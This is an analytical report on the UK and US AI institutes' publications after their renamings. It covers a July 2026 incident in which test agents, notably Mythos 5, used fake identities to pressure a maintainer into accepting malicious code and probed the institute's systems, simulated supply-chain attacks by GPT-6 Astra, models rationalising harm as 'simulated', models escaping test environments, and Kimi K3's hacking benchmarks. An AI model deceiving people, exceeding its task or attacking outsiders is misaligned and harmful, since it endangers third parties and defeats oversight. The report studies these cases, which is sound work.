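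One case in the July post looks more serious in hindsight. The institute had set up a test incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. One model kept trying and used a service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### The incident of July 2026

A week after that post came out, the institute discovered a similar incident in which the targets were outsiders. On the morning of 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems, and the institute stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* says that some of the agents under test had been acting against real people and organizations on the internet since 25 July. The institute published its account on 4 August.

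The agents were working on a hacking exercise in which the institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one. In the worst case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source software project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
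|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

On these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single agent. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself, but the gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is too large to dismiss.

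The institute found no lasting harm, but it described the margin as narrow in several cases because people's caution, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented the damage. A member of the public suspected that some of the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what a capable attacker could do with them, so the agents did not break out of their test environment. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the task, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. The institute had set no rule against contacting outsiders, because it thought models trained to behave well did not need one. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models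 improved.

The consequences were mostly for the institute itself. Besides the two-month pause in its riskiest tests, it:

- notified GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind
- contacted the other people and organizations affected
- began to search its past tests for similar behavior
- planned live monitoring of tests and tighter limits on internet access
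- asked METR to carry out an independent review

Open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second organization disclosed similar cases on the same day, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported incidents of their own. The institute's account is still unusually frank for a government body. It named both companies' models, gave the number of runs for each, and described its own mistakes within a week of finding them.

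An attack on widely used software is clearly a national security matter when a foreign intelligence service is behind it. Nobody directed this one, and the harm came from an agent pursuing a legitimate task by unacceptable means. A body that studied only hostile people misusing AI might have treated the episode as an engineering failure and not investigated further.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

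The institute's next report followed directly from the incident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would make the same kind of attack on outsiders. AISI used Petri again, so a model simulated the whole exercise and nothing could reach a real person. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and asked Astra only to complete a hacking test.

GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in 29.2% of the UK institute's simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). The institute found lower rates for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd that relied on other reports, gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra made these attacks between four and five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

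In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI wrote that in its own tests the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, since OpenAI was summarizing many tests and the institute had chosen one situation because models had recently behaved badly in it. A customer who had read only OpenAI's summary would have expected the newer model to behave better in general, without the warning about this situation that the institute's report added.

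The simulation is also the result's main weakness. A model might correctly guess that the people in the exercise are not real and attack them for that reason. If so, the 29.2% would be weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra does to real people.

### The inquiry into Mythos 5

The institute addressed this objection in an October inquiry into how alignment failures, as opposed to weak security, had contributed to the July incident (AISI, 2026). Its researchers rebuilt the original exercise as a simulation, read the models' reasoning, and asked the models what they were allowed to do.

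In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most marked in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

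The researchers concluded that testers should count bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The argument is persuasive for Mythos 5, whose belief that it was in a simulation was wrong on the one occasion when it mattered. It also makes the GPT-6 Astra result harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show how often that model would attack a real target. If models routinely give bad reasons for what they do, reading their reasoning is also a less reliable way to supervise them.

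Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day, despite reports a few weeks earlier that it had declined to let the institute test new models. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic treated the behavior as severe, and describes the behavior as overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic's harsh judgment is some evidence that the behavior was serious, because companies have reasons to play down their own models' faults.

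Both inquiries found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. They gave different explanations for why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are better at recognizing tests, in which case some of the improvement would disappear in real use. The sabotage tests have the same problem, since all the Claude models in the April round could tell the institute's scenarios from real work when asked.

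## How does the 2026 joint report on Kimi K3 compare with those of 2024?

The UK institute and the US center published their first joint report under their new names on 23 July 2026. It covers the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. The joint reports of 2024 covered two American models on several subjects, and the institutes tested both before release with the developers' cooperation. The 2026 report was quicker and drew a firmer conclusion, but it is much shorter and harder to check.

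K3 had already caused alarm in Washington. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the White House technology adviser David Sacks warned on 17 July that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, noting that a Chinese model had taken first place on Frontend Code Arena, an AI evaluation platform, for the first time.

### What the institutes found

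UK AISI and CAISI published results from two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that tests a model's ability to attack the Chrome browser. CAISI had already used it on GLM-5.2. According to the technology news site TechInformed, it grades 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second test, "The Last Ones", is UK AISI's simulated company network.

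The table combines the institutes' results with the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
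| Attempts that completed "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | None | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was therefore the strongest open-weight model the institutes had tested at hacking, but it was still well behind the leading American models. It achieved code execution in none of the 41 tasks, but a model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would still fail all 41 about one time in 20, so K3 may still be able to do it. Reaching step 17 doesn't mean that K3 did half the work, because the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed.

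The institutes concluded from the one completed attempt that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. One success in ten is weak evidence of how often it would succeed, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try more than once, and at a 10% success rate, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

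The price of an attempt matters for the same reason. In its July post on open-weight models, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The joint report gives no cost for K3. Failed attempts could also alert defenders in a real network, but the simulation has no defenders.

### How large was the gap?

The 44-point gap on ExploitBench depends on which American models the institutes chose. The institutes did not name those models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

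The center's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, helps narrow down which models were in the unnamed group. On the same test, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, about half the unnamed models' average. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports, so the setup may have changed a little, but that rise is too small to explain the difference. The unnamed group probably consisted of newer models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which the UK institute was testing that month.

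K3 was only about eight points behind GPT-5.5, which was roughly three months old, but it was far behind the newest American models because they had just improved a great deal. The institutes' phrase "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean American models in general.

Results on the simulated network suggest a somewhat longer lag. K3's 17 steps were close to the average of 16 in the UK institute's April report for Opus 4.6, which was just over five months older. The joint report does not convert any of its results into months. The Decoder judged that the results fit the UK institute's earlier estimate of four to seven months, and these comparisons mostly agree with that estimate.

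The Decoder also suggested that K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, as Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had alleged. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so those answers would contain few examples of it. This is plausible, but the institutes published no evidence about how Moonshot trained K3. A month earlier, GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in hacking than overall, so Chinese models are not all especially weak at hacking.

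### The limits the institutes stated

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary and said it drew on a small set of benchmarks. Because of the way K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests. K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

The results may also understate what K3 can do. AISI had acknowledged in its post on open-weight models that its setup probably understated their abilities, because it had not tuned its methods to them. In 2024, by contrast, the institutes adjusted their setup to each model before the full tests.

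Irregular, a company that had worked with the UK institute on how testing budgets affect hacking scores, later removed one of these limits by running K3 on its own computers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests. K3 did well on short technical tasks. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, which closed models first did in early 2026. K3 solved nothing on the hardest set, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software.

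Irregular's results support the joint report's main findings that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still behind the best closed models. They also suggest that the gap was shrinking on some long tasks.

### Side by side with 2024

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Nov 2024 | o1, Dec 2024 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, US | OpenAI, US | Moonshot AI, China |
| Time of testing | Before release | Before release | After release, before the weights were due |
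| Release to publication | Four weeks | 13 days | Seven days |
| Subjects | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development | Cyber, with one finding on safeguards |
| Comparison models | Three American models, all named | Four American models, all named | GLM-5.2 by name, and an unnamed American group |
| Length | 47 pages and a summary | 34 pages and a summary | One web page |
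| Overall judgment | None | None | Can attack small, weakly defended networks |

The K3 report covers a narrower range of subjects than the 2024 reports, which matters most in biology. The 2024 reports at least included American results on laboratory research, but nothing in the K3 report helps a reader judge whether the model could assist with a biological weapon. The hosting problem may explain part of this, since it limited even the cyber tests.

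In 2024 the institutes measured how often particular jailbreaks got past the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards. In 2026 they reported only that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive operations. They gave no refusal rate and did not compare K3's safeguards with those of American models, which they tested with the developers' outer layer of protection switched off. K3's safeguards are very probably weaker than those on the American products customers can buy, but the report did not measure the difference.

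Unlike the 2024 reports, the K3 report does not warn against treating its results as a verdict on safety, and it states directly what the model could do to a real target. The UK institute had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, so the firmer tone probably comes more from better tests than from K3's country of origin. The tests are better because a 32-step attack on a network is closer to real crime than a set of separate puzzles.

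In 2024 the developers received the findings before release and had time to change their products. The institutes did not say whether they had shared their 2026 findings with Moonshot. They published the joint report four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights, and Moonshot went ahead with the release. AISI had warned in its July post that developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it is out. The people best placed to use the findings were therefore those who defend company networks, but the joint report contains no advice for them.

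Moonshot changed course with its next model. In October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the training data, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim would not have ruled out releasing K3's weights, because K3 was well short of the frontier. The joint report may have influenced Moonshot, but China had also proposed export controls on AI hacking technology the week before, which gave the company a domestic reason to change.

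### How the two governments presented it

The American and British versions of the report share a title. NIST's page opens with three findings: K3 is significantly below the leading models, it is above GLM-5.2, and its safeguards allow help with attacks. On its list of posts, AISI summarized the report in one sentence, saying that K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". That sentence leaves out the two less comforting findings, though it has little room for them.

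NIST's page does not mention Lutnick, whose remarks in the DeepSeek announcement went beyond the findings. The institutes may have found neutral language easier to agree on, or the center may have continued the plainer style of its other 2026 reports.

Other people drew political conclusions from the joint report. Shen presented the results as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI. That reading is fair for hacking, but the report did not test the web programming that Sacks had cited. Khanna used the report to argue the opposite in his August letter to Lutnick. He quoted the finding on safeguards and added that K3 had since escaped from a test environment run by outside researchers and reached the open internet. He asked how Lutnick's department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models.

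The report supports both readings, because a model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous to a poorly defended company. Khanna's focus on Chinese models is harder to justify, because in the week of the joint report OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

That incident was central to the argument in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), which the London policy institute published the day after the joint report. It advised the UK not to copy any American restrictions on Chinese models, because a ban would hurt British firms that cannot afford the leading American models. It also argued that a model's abilities matter more than its origin and that the UK institute's technical credibility was the country's main asset. The K3 report is consistent with this advice in concentrating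 on what the model can do, but not in comparing a named Chinese model with American ones that readers cannot identify.

### What the report shows about cooperation

Nineteen months after their last joint report, the two bodies tested Kimi K3 and agreed on a text within a week, which is evidence that their working relationship survived both renamings. They also published a single set of findings, whereas in 2024 each institute reported its own results. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests".

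The institutes may have worked just as separately on the 2026 report. Its description of the simulated network matches a passage in the UK institute's July post almost word for word, and both give 11 steps for GLM-5.2. The chart of ability over time uses the US center's scoring method. The most likely explanation is that each institute contributed the test it already had, though they did not say who ran what.

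The choice of a Chinese model also made cooperation easier. The 2024 reports depended on the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI described in ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). Testing K3 itself required no American company's consent, and the report could not embarrass an American company or disclose an unreleased American product. The report therefore does not show that the two bodies could still publish together on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

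American companies were still involved. The institutes tested the leading American models without the safeguards that customers get, which normally requires the developer's cooperation. This may be one reason the report gives only a group average for these models, but the institutes did not explain this.

Before the joint report, the UK institute had said it intended to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. The day after the weights were due, the institute discovered the incident that led it to pause its riskiest cyber tests. By 25 November, AISI had listed no fuller assessment of K3 among its posts, and NIST still described the results as preliminary on its page, last updated on 12 August.

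## Did the renaming cause these changes?

The Kimi K3 report ended a 19-month gap in joint publishing, but the renamings may not have caused the gap. Changes that followed the renamings could have come from the new names, from instructions that ministers gave around the same time, or from events that would have happened anyway, such as a new president taking office. Only one change in what the two bodies publish, the American turn to Chinese models, has a documented link to an instruction. There is very little evidence that any of the changes came from a name alone.

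### What came first

Some of the changes began before the renamings:

| Change in publishing | Date | Timing relative to the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reports stop | After 18 December 2024 | Two months before the UK's, over five before the US's |
| US results on named American models stop | After 17 January 2025 | Four and a half months before |
| US reports on Chinese models start | 30 September 2025 | Almost four months after, and about two months after the AI Action Plan |
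| UK reports on named models resume | 26 November 2025 | Nine months after |
| UK publishes pooled trends | 18 December 2025 | Ten months after |
| UK reports on hacking start | April 2026 | Almost 14 months after |

The first two dates are those of the last publication before a gap, so the change could not have begun earlier. A renaming cannot cause a gap that began before it, though it can help prolong one.

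The totals are weak evidence of cause because there are so few reports. The UK institute published two model reports in its first 15 months and seven in the 22 months since its renaming. If its publishing rate had never changed, chance alone would produce a split at least this weighted to the later period about one time in five. The same is true of the US body, which published two reports before its renaming and five after.

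The US body's shift away from reporting on American models is harder to attribute to chance. Two of its seven reports are on American models, and both came before the renaming. If the seven had come out in random order, the chance of that would be 1 in 21.

### Why the US reports are all on Chinese models

CAISI wrote in September 2025 that its DeepSeek evaluation responded to the Action Plan, and Lutnick's statement began by crediting the plan. The plan asked for tests of Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship, and CAISI's first two reports included them. In June, Lutnick had also told CAISI to assess the capabilities, adoption and security flaws of foreign systems, and the DeepSeek report covered all three.

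The administration also wanted to give the center more money for the same work. In the presentation *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) listed "analyzing frontier PRC models and vulnerabilities" among the tasks the extra money would fund.

The rival explanation is that Chinese developers began releasing strong open-weight models, which any testing body would have wanted to examine, so some reports would probably have appeared without an instruction. The UK institute had no order to study China specifically, and it still published on three Chinese models in July 2026. There is also a reasonable public-interest case for such reports. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal on law and security, argued in August 2026 that testing Chinese models and publishing the results would correct an "imbalance in transparency" with American ones. It added that a ban without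 published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

But the rise of Chinese models explains only why the center reported on them, not why it reported on nothing else. The best test case is gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which the center could test without OpenAI's permission. It was almost as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's model, but the center used it only for comparison. Neither a developer's veto nor the secrecy of an unreleased product can explain that choice, so the center's instructions are the most likely reason.

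The instructions did not control everything the center published. It stopped publishing censorship results after December 2025, although the plan had asked for them. Khanna called this "a critical gap" in August 2026 and asked Lutnick whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda. The plan seems to have had more influence on which country's models the center reported on than on what it reported about them.

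### Why the US center has published no report on American models

None of the 2025 instructions forbade reports on American models, so this silence needs a separate explanation.

The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February 2025. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) credited her with the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither body had a permanent head by 20 February. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, expected to lose their jobs at any moment, and described the institute as "gutted".

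Despite that forecast, the institute's core seems to have survived. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that many people thought the small center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. The upheaval probably explains the silence between January and September 2025, but it doesn't easily explain what the center published afterward. The center released five reports in the next ten months. It had already run GPT-5 and Opus 4 through the tests in its DeepSeek report, so a report on either would not have taken much more work.

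Congress gave the center $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026) asking for more. Transformer counted about $15 million because it added a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Because of that difference, Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's, while ABC News put it at about eight times.

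A budget this small limits how much the center can publish, but it doesn't determine whose models the center writes about. The administration also asked Congress to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory funding by 14%, according to Gates and Szakal. Kratsios had told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

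Gates and Szakal's reasons for the increase were faster innovation, "global adoption of American AI" and American dominance over foreign competitors in the market. Publishing the faults of American products would not obviously serve any of these goals.

AI developers can refuse access to unreleased models, or grant it on condition that the results stay private. But Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK institute access, and it published what it found, including unflattering results. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also called for a stronger US center in the week before the press reported the order to pause the center's reports. The developers' wishes could explain the difference between the two countries only if their American agreements have stricter terms on publishing than their British ones. The US center renegotiated its agreements with both companies under Trump, and neither side has published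 the terms.

**Sensitive results.** Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed how the White House thought about testing. In one week, the national cyber director's office held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the security risks of advanced models. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI systems used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Trump's order on frontier models and the reported pause in the center's reports followed in June.

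Fear of misuse is a plausible reason for the US institute's silence after April 2026, but not for the ten months before that. The UK institute reported on Mythos Preview's hacking ability within two weeks of the model's announcement. The two allied governments made opposite decisions about the same model, so its danger alone does not explain either decision.

Rivalry inside the administration may have contributed. Gizmodo, summarizing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that some officials thought the June order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. The Journal called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Cairncross.

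Of the possible causes, the change of president best fits the whole period, because the last US results on a named American model came out three days before Trump took office. The renaming, the Action Plan, the new directors and the June order all came from the same administration, so the dates cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the people who chose it. The link to the change of president is still an inference, because no public document from before June 2026 contains an instruction to the center to avoid reporting on American models.

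### Why joint reports stopped

The link between the renamings and the gap in joint reports is weak. Neither government told the institutes in its 2025 announcements to stop publishing together. Transformer described their agreement to share research and testing as still in place in July 2026, and both institutes tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6 before its release that February.

The two institutes kept testing the same American models but stopped publishing together about them. The US center was not publishing its own reports on American models either, so the same cause probably explains both. The report that ended the gap was about a Chinese model, which supports this.

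Kelly's departure may have strained relations with the UK institute at first, since she had overseen the US institute's work with similar bodies abroad. Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation of American technology could also have strained them, but this is less likely because the UK institute has no regulatory power.

### What drove the British reports

Kyle's instructions probably didn't determine what the UK institute published. His remark in Munich about not discussing results publicly suggested that it would publish less, but nine months later it published results for three named Claude models. The Trends Report, which doesn't name its models, is closer to what Kyle described, but the institute had already left out model names in its May 2024 post.

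A change of government might explain the American record, but it can't explain the British one. Kyle's Labour Party took office in July 2024 and was in power for both joint reports and everything that followed.

The subjects of the newer reports fit the institute's new name. Six of the seven are about hacking or what models do during hacking tests, whereas the 2024 reports covered a wider range. But the institute published the first of those six almost 14 months after it became the Security Institute, just as Mythos Preview appeared. The simpler explanation is that models had become able to complete long attacks by themselves. The new mandate could still have had a delayed effect if the institute had to build harder tests first. The record doesn't rule that out, and both causes may have played a part.

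Kyle's instruction to test models of any origin also allowed the institute's reports on Chinese models, but the release of GLM-5.2, then probably the strongest open-weight model, seems to have prompted them. The institute published the first of these reports 17 months after the instruction and within weeks of the release.

The institute's schedule is busier in 2026 despite a 9% cut in its funding. DSIT, its parent department, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The companies' cooperation matters more than funding, because it determines which American models the institute can test early.

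### How the first reactions hold up

Outsiders disagreed about both renamings at the time, and the publication record now makes it possible to check some of what they predicted.

In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the UK institute was no longer watching AI's effects on society and no longer seemed focused on the danger of AI "running amok". Both predictions were wrong. The institute published large studies of political persuasion, and alignment and control became the largest theme in its posts. On these points, Kyle's promise of continuity has been more accurate than Meyer's doubts.

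Meyer also saw the change as part of a British effort to align with Trump, since the UK and the US had both just refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. That may be right about the politics at the time, but the UK institute has since published far more unwelcome findings about American models than the US center has.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a narrower criticism in the same article. He said the government seemed no longer to treat bias and discrimination as a priority and might leave a range of harms unaddressed. He was right about the UK AI institute's plans on bias, but what readers lost was mostly promised work rather than existing publications.

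The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, was worried about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, warned that "under the banner of security" the UK institute might give AI systems "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and approve them before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

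The institute has published findings that reflect badly on AI systems. It found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and it reported that agents attacked real people in its own exercises. Closer ties with the security services did not stop it from publishing. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director, according to Transformer. Two months later, the institute resumed reporting on named models.

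"Piecemeal" is a fairer criticism, because each recent report covers one subject and depends on access that two companies can withdraw. Khlaaf's concern also has some support in chemistry and biology, where the institute works with the defense laboratory and has published no results for any named general-purpose model. But the secrecy may be older than the renaming, because the institute was already withholding its biology findings in 2024, and Kyle described the collaboration with the laboratory in the present tense ten days after announcing it.

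The academic paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the UK institute's accountability as adequate. It finds that the institute's reports, open-source testing software and Trends Report provide more transparency than any voluntary arrangement. That judgment is fair, except that the Trends Report does not name the models. The paper criticizes the renaming for removing civil society's concerns, which gives people affected by AI fewer ways to challenge it.

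It also says the institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, first from broad safety to narrower national security concerns and then with the rebranding. If so, the new name formalized a change that was already under way.

Opinions on the American renaming were just as divided. The day after Lutnick announced it, Carvao (2025), whose commentaries appear on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, pointed out a contradiction in the announcement. The center was to ensure that AI met national security standards, but those standards were not to limit innovators. A month later, Carvao called the renaming "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness "above all".

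By contrast, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie reported this for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson expected the center to examine both domestic and foreign models, and thought the real challenge was giving it enough money and authority.

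Carson was right that testing would continue and that the center lacked money and influence. Carvao was right about accountability, since the public has received no report on an American model. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them, ABC News reported.

The phrase "above all" now looks too strong, given the testing agreements of May 2026 and the directive a month later that made Anthropic disable a model. The administration came to care more about the risks of American models but did not become more willing to publish evidence about them.

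### The name and the instructions behind it

Both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name and announced a stronger focus on national security, but the two publication records did not move in the same direction. The UK institute has published five reports on American models since its renaming, while the US center has published none. This suggests that the name change was not decisive. The governments' instructions differed more than the names did, since only Trump's plan called for publication, and only about Chinese models.

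However, the instructions explain the US institute's publications better than the UK institute's. Nothing Kyle said in 2025 suggested that the UK institute would publish a series of detailed reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Its own judgment, its larger budget and the companies' consent probably mattered more.

Two countries are too few to settle the question, because they differ in many other ways. Only the US had a change of government and is home to the companies whose models matter most. A government has a reason to be gentler with its own industry, and the US center belongs to a department whose main job is to promote American business. The UK institute has reported mostly on other countries' products. The closest it has to a domestic company to test is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. The institute has published no model report on DeepMind's models,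 but it has published none on Meta's or xAI's either.

The US center took its third name in autumn 2026 and kept the same six duties, so that change might have been a cleaner test of whether renaming affects what it publishes. But only about two months have passed, and the center was already publishing very little. The planned move of three of its senior officials to the White House also gives any later change in its reports at least two possible causes.
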